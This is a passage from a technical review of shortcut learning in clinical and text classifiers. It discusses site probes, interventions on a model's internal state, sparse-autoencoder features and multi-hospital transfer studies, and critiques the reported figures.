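| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
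|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people warier. The median answer fell from 4 to 3 even among those who had not been told about the possible shortcuts. But 3 is neutral, and a team with a neutral view of a model may well deploy it. Some of the wariness was also indiscriminate, since people who saw the influential training images gave normal classifiers a median of 3 too. Only the method that scores named concepts led people to reject the bad classifiers, and only when they already knew about the possible shortcuts. That method can't score a shortcut until someone names it.

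Words may be easier to interpret than images, because a clinician who sees "dc" at the top of a list will know what it means. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, which found that the success of attribution depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. Hospital records also have features comparable to the blur, such as the length of a note, the layout of a template and the timing of blood tests. These are properties of the whole record, so a method that scores single items has no obvious way to represent them.

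### Reading the hospital from the model's state

A site probe measures how well a record's source can be predicted from a model's internal state. An investigator runs the model on records from several hospitals, saves the state at some layer, and trains a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict the hospital from that state. The investigator then tests the classifier on other patients. Zhang and Li used such a probe to check how well their method hid which hospital a record came from.

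A probe's accuracy can only be interpreted through comparisons. If a classifier that sees only word counts can identify the hospital equally well, the probe's result is more informative about the notes than about the model. Training a probe on shuffled hospital labels shows how much of its accuracy comes from memorising. Running the probe separately among patients with the same outcome also helps, because if one hospital has more sick patients, the probe can otherwise use signs of sickness to guess the hospital.

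Even a good probe result covers only half of what a site shortcut requires. Ding and colleagues use the term *confounding by provenance* for the case where a model links signs of a record's source to how common the label is in that source. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, express this as a product. Let w be the part of a text that has nothing to do with the label, such as a hospital's abbreviations. For texts from two or more sources,

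P(Y=1 | w) = sum over sources z of P(Y=1 | source z) × P(source z | w)

The label was positive in 41.1% of the drug-abuse passages from Washington and 19.8% of those from Boston. If a passage's wording makes Washington 90% likely, the formula gives 0.9 × 41.1% + 0.1 × 19.8%, or about 39%. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 describe recognising the source, and a probe measures something close to that. The percentages are how common the label is in each source. The model has a shortcut only if it combines the two. When a hospital changes whom it screens, its percentage goes out of date, and the predictions can get worse even if the model still recognises the source perfectly.

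Tan and colleagues built a stress test for this using the same principle as Ding and colleagues. They sampled training data in which about 20% of the texts from one source and about 80% from the other were positive, then tested the classifiers on a range of mixes, including one with the rates swapped. In every training and test set, half of the texts were positive and each source supplied half of the texts. The next table shows each classifier's accuracy on the group of texts it handled worst when the rates were swapped.

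| Training method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death, from clinical notes | Hate speech online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% |
| Discarding texts until source and label are unrelated | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Adversarial training to hide the source | 85% | 36% | 52% |

The results varied by 2 to 6 points between random seeds, so the differences on drug abuse are small. On the other two tasks, discarding texts clearly helped. Discarding texts only removes the advantage of using the source to guess the label. The remaining notes keep their local wording, so a probe could presumably still recognise the source. Adversarial training, which is meant to hide the source, made almost no difference.

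This suggests that how readable the site is is a weak indicator of how much the model relies on it. Another possible explanation for the adversarial result is that the attempt to hide the source failed. Tan and colleagues observed that texts from different sources remained apart in the models' internal space, and that a related method for matching the sources did not easily close the gap.

A classifier's score on the original mix did not predict how well it would do on the swapped mix. However, performance fell almost linearly as the test mix moved away from the training mix, with a linear fit explaining between 86% and 97% of the variation. A hospital that knows its own mix could therefore use this fit to estimate how well a classifier would perform there. Tan and colleagues trained at only one strength and direction of association, and they recommend testing both directions.

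Ding and colleagues tested another remedy, backdoor adjustment. In its basic form, the classifier receives the source as an input during training, so it should rely less on wording that reveals the source. At prediction time, it averages its predictions over all the sources in fixed proportions. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* found that classifiers built on large pretrained models are somewhat robust to changes in the mix even when uncorrected, and considerably more robust with this kind of adjustment.

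### Turning a probe into a test of reliance

A little geometry shows why a perfect probe is compatible with no reliance at all. The last step of a classifier usually multiplies the internal state h by a list of weights and adds a constant:

log-odds = weights · h + constant

A probe can tell two hospitals apart equally well whether or not the model's prediction depends on the difference between them. Let s be a direction of length 1 in the model's internal space along which the hospitals differ, and let w be the weights that convert a patient's internal state to log-odds. Moving the state a distance d along s changes the log-odds by d × (w · s). If the hospitals lie 4 units apart along s, with little spread within each, a probe can separate them almost without error. Moving a patient's state those 4 units has no effect on the prediction if w is at right angles to s, but if w · s is 0.5, it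 adds 2 to the log-odds and raises a 20% risk to 65%.

In earlier layers the state still has to pass through many nonlinear steps, so no single product gives the answer. The investigator has to change the state and run the rest of the model. A test could go like this:

1. **Find the direction.** Subtract the average state at hospital A from the average at hospital B, using patients with the same outcome and similar illness. Without that matching, the direction will partly represent how sick the patients are.
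2. **Change the state.** Either erase the direction by replacing h with h − (h · s)s, or move A's patients by the difference between the averages, so that they look to the later layers as if they came from B.
3. **Run the remaining layers** on patients who played no part in step 1, and record the change in log-odds.
4. **Repeat with control directions.** Use random directions of the same size and a direction computed from shuffled hospital labels. Any large disturbance can change a prediction.
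5. **Train a new probe after erasing.** If it still finds the hospital, the model may be using whatever remains, and a small effect in step 3 proves little.
6. **Repeat the stress test.** If the model now holds up better when the label rates are swapped, the direction carried at least part of the shortcut.

Elazar and colleagues called the erasing version "amnesic probing" in 2021. A clear effect in step 3, well above the controls, is evidence of reliance that a probe alone cannot give. It doesn't show that the reliance is harmful, which step 6 addresses.

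*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) shows that information can be easy to read from a model's internal state at depths where changing it has little effect on the model's answer. The researchers gave discharge summaries to eleven open language models and looked for directions in the internal state that represent 17 broad categories of disease, such as circulatory or respiratory conditions. The categories were about equally readable at nearly every depth. The researchers then asked the models to choose a category and added the matching direction to the internal state. In one model with 8 billion parameters, this produced a swing of 0.283 in the probability of the correct answer at the most responsive depths, but only 0.022 at other depths where the category was just as easy to read.

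The small figure shows that anyone who chooses a layer by probe accuracy may be testing the wrong place. The model may still use the information at those depths, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the state only at the last token of the prompt, and a layer may hold information at earlier tokens that later layers pick up.

### Splitting the state into features

A probe needs a named target, so it shares the main weakness of edits. Sparse autoencoders start without one. Neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things at once, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions and rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few of them:

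state ≈ constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on the current input. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the total activity, so most fᵢ are zero for any given word. To find out what a feature represents, people look at the texts that activate it most.

The best demonstration that this can remove a shortcut is now two years old. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. The training data gave no reason to prefer one cue over the other. The researchers estimated the effect of each feature on the classifier's output if they set its activity to zero:

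effect of feature i = output with fᵢ = 0 − normal output

A person then inspected the features with large effects and switched off those they judged irrelevant to the profession. The test data contained men and women in both professions.

| Classifier | Matches the profession | Matches the gender | Accuracy in the worst of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
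| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Removing features brought its agreement with gender close to chance, without requiring examples that separated the two cues. This is much stronger evidence than a list of highlighted words, because the method selects features by their effect on the output, and removing them improved results on the test data.

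The task suited the method, though. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and most people can recognise a feature that responds to "she" and "her". A feature that responds to late-evening creatinine tests would be much harder to judge, because someone might take it for a sign of kidney trouble, which it partly is. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's internal states, and a shortcut in that remainder would have no feature to switch off.

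### Checking what a feature responds to

Even a feature that looks easy to interpret may have the wrong label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seem to represent reasoning because they are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. They took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the words that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into short web texts that contained no reasoning, and measured the feature's activity again.

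Between 45% and 90% of the candidate reasoning features became significantly more active when words were inserted. That range includes weak effects, and each feature was classified by its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting words. In the main results, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed large effects. Still, many supposed reasoning features respond to words such as "wait" or "let".

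For 248 features that passed this test, a language model guessed what each one detected and wrote counterexamples. Some contained the suspected pattern without any reasoning, and others paraphrased real reasoning in a way that barely activated the feature. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, so a feature that tracks reasoning imperfectly would probably fail them too. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model may spread reasoning over many features, which this method would miss.

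They offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour surface cues. Suppose an internal state contains a stable cue with strength 1 in a single direction, and a richer pattern with the same total energy (strength squared) spread over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. A sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount, say 0.2, and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its energy, while the spread-out pattern keeps only about 1%. This simplified picture ignores how real autoencoders train.

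That bias is partly useful for finding shortcuts. If it holds for clinical text, a stock discharge phrase should produce a clear feature, while a patient's readiness to go home may not, because clinicians express it in many different ways. However, an investigator could see a feature that is active on the notes of patients who go home early and wrongly label it "recovering well". Inserting "dc" into the notes of patients who are plainly not recovering would test that label. A workflow shortcut spread over many events would be as hard to find as reasoning was for Ma and colleagues.

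Features can also miss cases they should cover. If two things often occur together, the autoencoder may learn a narrow feature for the combination instead of a broad one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may cover only the short ones. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by randomly replacing 30% of the words during training. On eight datasets unlike the training data, probes built on the resulting features did better by about 1.5 points for one language model and 2.4 for another, but still did worse than probes on the raw internal state. An ordinary probe is therefore the safer choice if the aim is only to learn whether a model encodes the hospital.

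Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a similar check on their clinical features. For each disease category, they took the ten features that identified it best and counted how many were active on different kinds of text. All ten were active on full discharge summaries from the category. In one family of models, an average of only 2.0 to 2.7 were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", 0.3 to 0.6 on summaries from a neighbouring category, and almost zero on sentences about sport or food. The researchers conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation and not just to disease names.

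The checks support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. A cardiology ward may have its own template and stock phrases, which would appear in full summaries of circulatory disease but not in a bare diagnosis or a summary from the respiratory ward. Features that encoded the ward's style would therefore pass every check. The same directions kept 45% to 86% of their advantage over chance on questions written by patients, who don't use ward templates, which is some evidence against this explanation. The rest of the advantage could still be partly due to style. Inserting one ward's stock phrases into another ward's summaries, as Ma and colleagues did with words, would help show whether it is.

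The steering experiments had good controls. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half. They compared the real directions with random ones, directions for the wrong disease, directions learned from shuffled labels, and the direction that most directly raises the probability of the answer letter. In the five Qwen models, adding the right direction increased the probability of the correct answer by 0.04 to 0.08. In the six Gemma models, the gain was at most 0.02. The interval included zero for two of them, and random directions did slightly better in one. This is reasonable evidence that the Qwen models use these directions causally, but the evidence for the Gemma models is weak. Because the strength was chosen for its effect, the experiments also show only that a model can respond to a direction, not that it normally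 uses it. Removing the amount of the direction that an ordinary note produces would come closer to testing normal use.

All the summaries came from the Boston database MIMIC-IV, so the study can't show whether a feature keeps its meaning at another hospital. Marks, Ma, Narayanaswamy and their colleagues also didn't compare hospitals or work with a model of coded events. For a health-record model, an investigator could keep the autoencoder fixed, run it on a second hospital's records, and check whether each important feature is still active for the same conditions. A feature that is active for kidney disease at one hospital but for routine admission panels at the other would be a strong candidate for the erasing test.

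### Features as an alarm for unfamiliar notes

Sparse autoencoders can also raise an alarm when an input looks strange to the model, without anyone interpreting the features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose an "energy score" for each input:

energy = reconstruction error / typical error + sum over features of activity × log[(1 − p) / p]

Here p is the fraction of training examples on which a feature was active. A feature active on 1% of them gets a weight of 4.6, while one active on half gets zero. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the state badly or uses rare features to reconstruct it.

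The researchers tested the idea by adding typing errors. A small model trained on clean children's stories activated nearly 30% more features when every word contained an error. Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, also activated more features. Its score on a general knowledge test dropped from 66.7% to 51.0% when only 5% of the words in the questions had errors. A hospital's unfamiliar abbreviations might have a similar effect on a model and could lower its accuracy even if no shortcut is involved.

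The alarm responds to unusual inputs, whether or not they are misleading. A new note template could raise the score without affecting any predictions. By contrast, in the worked example from the theory section, the stock phrase is equally common at every site, so the average score would hardly change even at a site where the phrase had become misleading.

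## Testing sequence models at a second site

A test at a second site doesn't require anyone to suspect a cue first, as edits and probes do. If a model depends on a local habit that nobody has noticed, its predictions may go wrong where the habit is different. But as the theory section showed, a drop in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a shortcut, so how to interpret the result depends on what researchers hold fixed when they move the model and what they compare it with.

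### Four designs

In *direct transfer*, researchers apply the finished model unchanged to the second site's records. This is external validation in the strict sense, and the only design that tests the predictor a new hospital would receive. However, a drop in performance could reflect shortcuts, patients whose outcomes are harder to predict, unfamiliar codes or different definitions of the outcome, and direct transfer alone cannot separate these causes.

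In *leave-one-site-out* testing, researchers with data from several sites train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each site has been left out once. The spread of the scores shows how much the choice of site matters, which a single transfer can't show. Each round tests a different model, and none is the one researchers would finally train on all the sites, so the results describe the training method more than any particular model.

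In the third design, the usual one for health-record models, the new site keeps the pretrained network frozen, runs its own patients' records through it, and trains a small classifier, called a *head*, on the network's internal states and local labels. This tests whether the network's summary of a patient is useful at another site. In the fourth design, *local retraining*, the site trains a model on its own data for comparison. If that model does no better than the imported one, a low score for the imported model probably comes from the site and not from the move.

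Training a new head can hide a shortcut, as the worked example from the theory section shows. At site A, a stock phrase appears in the notes of 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and predictions from the genuine content alone are right 70% of the time. Suppose the model's internal state contains both the phrase and the content, and a second site trains a new head on that state.

| Habit at the second site | Direct transfer | Frozen model, new head | Content alone |
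|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at site A | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Phrase and label unrelated | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Association reversed | 20% | 80% | 70% |

In the last row, the new head learns to associate a *missing* phrase with a positive label. Accuracy returns to 80%, but the model still relies on the phrase, now in the opposite direction, and it will fail again when the second site changes its template. Accuracy alone would not reveal this. In the middle row, the new head does not use the phrase, so local training has removed the shortcut. An edit test on the new head can distinguish the two cases, because adding the phrase shifts the log-odds by −2.77 in the last row and does not change them in the middle row.

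Training on several sites can also hide a shortcut. If researchers pool site A with an equally large site where the association is reversed, the phrase becomes equally common among positives and negatives. A model that can't distinguish the sites then gains no accuracy from the phrase and gets 70% everywhere. But a model that identifies the site can learn both associations and get 80% at each. Its predictions at a third site depend on which of the two sites the new notes resemble, and only a test on a site outside the pool would reveal the problem.

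Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, may have seen this with chest X-rays. A network they trained on a Boston collection had an AUROC of 0.73 on images from Stanford. When they trained on Boston images together with a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the AUROC at Stanford fell to 0.69, although it stayed at 0.85 on held-out images from the training sources. Training on Boston and Stanford images together gave 0.77 on the NIH images, hardly better than the 0.76 from either source alone. The researchers suggest that the network identifies an image's source and then applies that source's shortcuts. However, both pooled training sets contained fewer images than the Boston collection alone, which could partly explain these results.

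### What a local head can recover

The first large test of a shared health-record model used the frozen design. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) tested a transformer with 141 million parameters that had been trained to predict the next event in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They tested it at SickKids, the Toronto children's hospital from the tokenization study, and on MIMIC-IV, whose patients are adults in Boston. The eight tasks were to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and five seriously abnormal blood results. The local comparison was gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

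| Model | Mean AUROC, Toronto | Mean AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Frozen Stanford model, local heads | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model trained further on local histories, local heads | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the last row differs significantly from the first. The further training also reduced the number of labels needed. With 128 labelled examples per task, the adapted model matched gradient boosting trained on all the labelled examples. This is good evidence that a pretrained network is worth sharing. It doesn't show whether a predictor still works after being moved to another hospital, because each hospital trained its own heads. Calibration was better than with gradient boosting at both hospitals, but this result has the same limitation.

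The averages also hide large differences between tasks. About two thirds of the frozen model's advantage in Toronto comes from one task, very low sodium, where it scored 0.925 against 0.783. Only 92 of the 37,960 Toronto patients had this outcome, and about 14 of them would have been in the test set. On long stays, the frozen model did clearly worse than gradient boosting (0.815 against 0.866).

Guo and colleagues also trained the same kind of network from scratch in Toronto. This comparison is fairer because only the source of the pretraining data differs. The local network scored 0.032 higher than the Stanford model on long stays and 0.055 higher on very high potassium, but both scored 0.774 on readmission. Predictions about disease therefore did not consistently transfer better than predictions about hospital routines. Some of the gap may come from the Stanford model ignoring codes outside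 its vocabulary, since it processed about half as many coded events in Toronto as the local network did.

Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) address this vocabulary problem in *PORTER*, a later model from the Toronto hospital. They replaced the fixed list of codes with short descriptions, such as "Measurement:" followed by the name of the test. A frozen text model converts each description into a list of numbers, and a separate part of the network handles measured values. The researchers pretrained PORTER on 2.1 million SickKids patients and trained local heads for 74 tasks there and 36 on MIMIC-IV.

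Their best experiment kept the same Toronto patients, prediction times and labels, and changed only the names of the events, from standard terms to the hospital's own. The two sets of descriptions had just two entries in common. Any loss in performance must therefore come from the naming, whereas in a real move between hospitals the patients and care would change too.

| Model, with heads trained on the target data | Toronto, original names | Toronto, new names | Boston |
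|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with random numbers in place of text | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Fixed list of codes from Toronto | 0.884 | Cannot run | 0.810 |
| Fixed list, pretrained on the target data | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.848 |

Guo and colleagues report that PORTER recovered 97.1% of the AUROC of a model trained on the new names. Guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, so comparing only the amounts above 0.5 is fairer, and by that measure PORTER recovered 93%. That is still a good result for a model that had seen almost none of these names.

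The random version tells us more about the frozen design. It gives every description an arbitrary list of numbers, so two names for the same blood test get unrelated numbers. After the renaming, almost all of the network's inputs were meaningless to it, yet the new heads still reached 0.780. They could do so because each name keeps the same numbers for every patient, which lets a head partly learn what the numbers stand for, and because the renaming doesn't change ages, timing or measured values.

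In Boston, the model with meaningful descriptions scored only 0.011 higher than the random version. The fixed-list model had to discard 69% of the Boston events and still scored 0.810. A mean AUROC of 0.823 is therefore weak evidence that clinical patterns learned in Toronto carried over. An untrained network with local heads would be a useful control, since it would show how much of the score comes from pretraining.

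### From Taiwanese claims to American records

Moving a model between countries changes the coding, the population and the organisation of care at once. In *Bridging the EHR Divide*, Zhang (2026) pretrained a separate model for each outcome on the insurance records of 3.98 million people in Taiwan. Training made the internal states of patients who later had the outcome more similar to one another. It did not do this for the other patients, because people can avoid an outcome such as a heart attack in many different ways. Zhang then adapted the models to labels from MIMIC-IV and from EHRSHOT, a public benchmark built from Stanford records.

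The table compares Zhang's models with the best published result for each task on EHRSHOT. The scores are AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC is stricter than AUROC for rare outcomes because it emphasizes the share of flagged patients who are true cases. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the outcome's frequency.

| Outcome | 16 labelled examples: best published / Taiwanese | All labels: best published / Taiwanese |
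|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.118 / 0.153 | 0.184 / 0.191 |
| High blood lipids | 0.183 / 0.234 | 0.258 / 0.297 |
| High blood pressure | 0.224 / 0.266 | 0.258 / 0.295 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.123 / 0.151 | 0.472 / 0.305 |
| Lupus | 0.017 / 0.036 | 0.179 / 0.093 |
| Long stay | 0.337 / 0.355 | 0.576 / 0.517 |
| Readmission | 0.297 / 0.243 | 0.412 / 0.343 |
| Intensive-care admission | 0.181 / 0.090 | 0.324 / 0.138 |

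With few labels, the Taiwanese models did better on all five diseases and worse on readmission and intensive-care admission. Zhang's explanation is that the biology of a disease is much the same in both countries, while the decision to admit someone depends on local practice and the supply of beds. This fits what Lasko and colleagues would predict about site-specific processes. The failure on intensive-care admission is too large to dismiss.

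But the divide has exceptions. With 16 examples, the imported model did well at predicting long stays, which depend heavily on local discharge habits. With all labels available, it fell far behind on two of the diseases. The comparison also gives each side an advantage. The published baselines include the Stanford model, which was tested on records from its own site, and Zhang's models had already trained on Taiwanese labels for the outcome being predicted.

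Differences in definition could explain part of the result for readmission. Zhang's Taiwanese label counts 30 days from one admission to the next and leaves out each patient's last recorded hospital stay, whereas EHRSHOT comes with its own labels. On MIMIC-IV, where Zhang applied the Taiwanese definitions, the readmission model pretrained in Taiwan scored 0.4195, and one pretrained in Boston scored 0.4205. This doesn't prove that readmission transfers well, because a model with no pretraining scored 0.4127, so there was little benefit to transfer. For long stays, the model pretrained in Taiwan scored 0.638, compared with 0.683 for the one pretrained in Boston and 0.554 for the one with no pretraining, so pretraining in Taiwan brought about two thirds of the benefit of pretraining in Boston. Zhang acknowledges that the experiments do not isolate the cause of the differences between outcomes.

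### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Direct transfer of a health-record model is rarer. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that follows about half a million British volunteers. The model takes a person's diagnoses and the age at each, along with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers then ran it on the records of 1.93 million Danes without changing its parameters.

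The average AUROC was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in a comparable British test, in which the model predicted diagnoses at least a year ahead. This is a small drop, particularly since the Danish data lacked information on body mass, smoking and drinking. The British score may also be slightly too high, because the training data included earlier records from most of the people in that test. Diseases that were easy to predict in Britain also tended to be easy to predict in Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76.

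Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned a clear shortcut from missing records in UK Biobank. UK Biobank gathers diagnoses from hospitals, general practitioners, questionnaires, and death and cancer registries, but it doesn't have every source for every participant. A person whose hospital records are missing therefore appears never to have had the diseases that hospitals usually diagnose. As a result, for diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicts rates about ten times higher in people who already have another hospital diagnosis than in people who don't. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection diagnosed in hospital in 93% of cases, the predicted rate is eight times higher.

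The researchers accept that some of this is medically sound, because people who have been in hospital are often sicker. But some of it reflects only which files the project obtained. An edit test would have trouble separating the two, because the model has no input for the source of a diagnosis. It must infer the source from which diseases are present, so there is no single item to remove.

The Danish test was poorly suited to exposing this shortcut. The Danish diagnoses come from a national hospital register, so the model treats practically everyone with a diagnosis as a person with hospital records. If it raises everybody's predicted rate of septicaemia by a similar factor, the AUROC stays the same, and only a calibration check would reveal that the rates are too high.

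A second artefact could not show up in Denmark. UK Biobank recruited living people, mostly aged 40 to 70, so its data contain no deaths before recruitment and then a sudden jump in deaths. Shmatko and colleagues warn that an analysis can wrongly attribute that jump to whatever staff recorded on the day of recruitment. For Delphi-2M, that would include body mass, smoking and drinking, which were the inputs missing from the Danish data.

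### Self-harm in triage notes

Nurses in emergency departments write a short note about each patient on arrival. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026) used these notes to count cases of self-harm, which diagnosis codes often miss. They developed their system at the Royal Melbourne Hospital and applied it unchanged at two other Australian hospitals, Latrobe, in a rural region, and Sunshine, in Melbourne's western suburbs.

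The system works in three stages. A general language model first discards clearly unrelated notes, which removes about 94% of them. It then extracts evidence of self-harm, such as the method and the intent, from the remaining notes. Finally, a logistic regression classifies each remaining note using the original text and part of this evidence. Only this last stage learns from labelled notes. The design partly resembles the split that Lasko and colleagues proposed, since one part turns local language into standard terms and another makes the prediction.

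The AUPRC was 0.887 at Royal Melbourne, 0.884 at Latrobe and 0.816 at Sunshine. AUROC alone would not have revealed the drop at Sunshine, because it was 0.985 at both Sunshine and Royal Melbourne. Only about 1% of the notes describe self-harm, and nearly all the others are easy to rule out, which keeps the AUROC high.

When Chen and colleagues trained the final stage on Sunshine's own notes, the AUPRC rose only to 0.824, so most of the drop at Sunshine did not come from having trained the classifier elsewhere. Sunshine may have harder cases or different labels. Some of the system's apparent false alarms there were overdoses with a documented wish to die, which the annotators had marked as negative. The comparison is imperfect because Sunshine's training set contained only 644 positive notes, against 1,082 at Royal Melbourne, and the first two stages still used prompts developed at Royal Melbourne.

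Moving the classifier changed which errors it made. Of the notes the imported version flagged at Sunshine, 29% were false alarms, compared with about 20% after local training, but the imported version also found more of the true cases. A hospital could correct much of this difference by choosing a new threshold, which needs some local labels but no new model.

ClinicalBERT, a fine-tuned clinical language model that read only the raw notes, scored 0.880 at Royal Melbourne, almost as high as the three-stage system. It scored 0.856 at Latrobe and only 0.737 at Sunshine. Both systems were tested on the same patients and labels at Sunshine, so harder cases alone are unlikely to explain why ClinicalBERT's score fell much further. It probably depended more on how nurses at Royal Melbourne write. That doesn't necessarily mean it learned a shortcut, since a smaller model may also fail to understand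 unfamiliar abbreviations. Retraining ClinicalBERT at Sunshine and editing the local phrases would help distinguish between these two explanations.

Time doesn't seem to explain the poorer results at Sunshine either. The notes there date from 2019 to 2022, later than the training data, but the three-stage system's performance barely changed on notes from 2018 to 2022 at the other two hospitals. Note length doesn't seem to explain the results, at least by itself. Sunshine's notes have a median of 47 tokens, against 21 at Royal Melbourne, but Latrobe's median is 43, and both systems did much better there.

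### Fake news and the length of an article

Length was probably more damaging in a study of Urdu news. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a language model separately on two collections of real and fake articles and tested each version on the other collection. In the first collection, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In the second, both kinds average around 165.

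The model trained on the first collection called 99.7% of the second collection fake, though only half of it was. A rule such as "long articles are fake" would produce this result. The model trained on the second collection, where length carries little information, did much better on the first, with 77.3% of its predictions correct. Testing in both directions can help reveal a shortcut, because a cue that exists in only one collection should mainly harm the model trained there, while a general difference between the collections should harm both models.

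The evidence that length is the cause is still indirect. Haroon also cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and retrained. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. This is little evidence either way, because the cut leaves much of the cue in place. An article that reaches the 50-word limit is still more likely to be fake than one that stops at 35. A better test would be to run the model that failed on the second collection's articles cut to 35 words. If it then classified many of them as real, that would strongly suggest length is the cause.

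Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for the failed transfer, but judging by the counts, this is probably the F1 for real articles alone. Macro F1 averages the scores for both classes, so a model that calls nearly everything fake in a balanced collection would get about 0.34. The transfer did fail, with an accuracy of 50.1%, but the reported score makes it look worse than guessing.

Haroon repeated the experiment with English news and with sarcasm. Both English transfers ended at about 50% accuracy. In one of the English collections, all the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, so a model can score perfectly there by recognising the agency's style. For sarcasm, a model trained on forum posts scored an F1 of 0.642 on tweets, while a model trained on tweets scored 0.688 on them, so the loss from moving is about 0.05. Comparing the first model's score on tweets with its 0.788 on other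 forum posts would overstate that loss as about 0.15. Haroon describes the run from tweets to forum posts both as a repeated collapse and as one that a technical error prevented, so it can't count as evidence. A software fault can also produce constant predictions, so the other collapsed runs would be more convincing if someone reproduced them.

Comparing the imported model with a locally retrained one would be misleading for the first Urdu collection. A model trained there scores 0.929, compared with 0.771 for the imported model. Part of that advantage may come from the length cue, so the imported model could make better use of content despite its lower score.

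### Estimating the drop without a second site

Many teams have no outside data. Ong Ly and colleagues propose a way to estimate how a model would do elsewhere by using only the original data:

1. Train and test the model as usual, and call its AUROC P(source).
2. Shuffle the contents of every example at random. For a recording, this means the order of the measurements, and for a text, the order of the words and of the letters within them.
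3. Train and test the same kind of model on the shuffled data, and call its AUROC P(shuffled).
4. Subtract whatever the shuffled model achieved beyond guessing:

P(estimated) = P(source) − P(shuffled) + 0.5

Shuffling a heart recording destroys the shape of every heartbeat, so an expert can no longer read it. The researchers argue that a model which still predicts the diagnosis must be using something else, such as the overall signal level of a particular machine, and they assume that this other cue will not predict the diagnosis at a new hospital.

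They compared the estimates with results on real outside data. The table shows the three kinds of sequence they tested.

| Data and task | At the original source | Shuffled | Estimated | Observed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Heart recordings, two heart conditions | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds, normal or abnormal | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

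On average across all the datasets, most of them images, the ordinary score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. For discharge summaries, the estimate was almost exactly right. The lung result is less informative than it looks, because the interval around the observed score runs from 0.38 to 0.81.

The estimate for heart recordings was much too pessimistic, probably because one of the two conditions was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages. Shuffling keeps the size of the voltages, so the method treats a genuine sign of disease as a shortcut. Consistent with this, a model trained on shuffled recordings still scored 0.60 on shuffled recordings from another country, while the average over all datasets was 0.52. The method can also produce estimates that are too optimistic. A shortcut that depends on word order, such as a stock phrase,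 disappears when the words are shuffled, so the formula does not subtract it.

Coded histories fit the assumption worst of all, because a shuffled history still contains a code for diabetes, and the code is just as meaningful in any position. Ong Ly and colleagues allow for other ways of removing the medical signal, and for hospital records it would make more sense to delete the clinical values and keep the timing. Leaving out the clinical values in Hendel's sepsis data lowered the AUROC only from 0.779 to 0.761, so the formula would predict an AUROC of 0.52 at a new hospital. That would be correct only if nothing about when staff take measurements carried over to the new hospital, which is hard to believe. The 0.52 figure is more useful for showing how much the prediction depends on whether those timing patterns carry over.

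### Adding one class from a centre

The best-known failure at a second site involved models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that these models did extremely well on held-out images from their training sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. The positive and negative images had largely come from different sources, so a model could tell them apart by source alone. The researchers found that the most reliable remedy was to collect data with less confounding.

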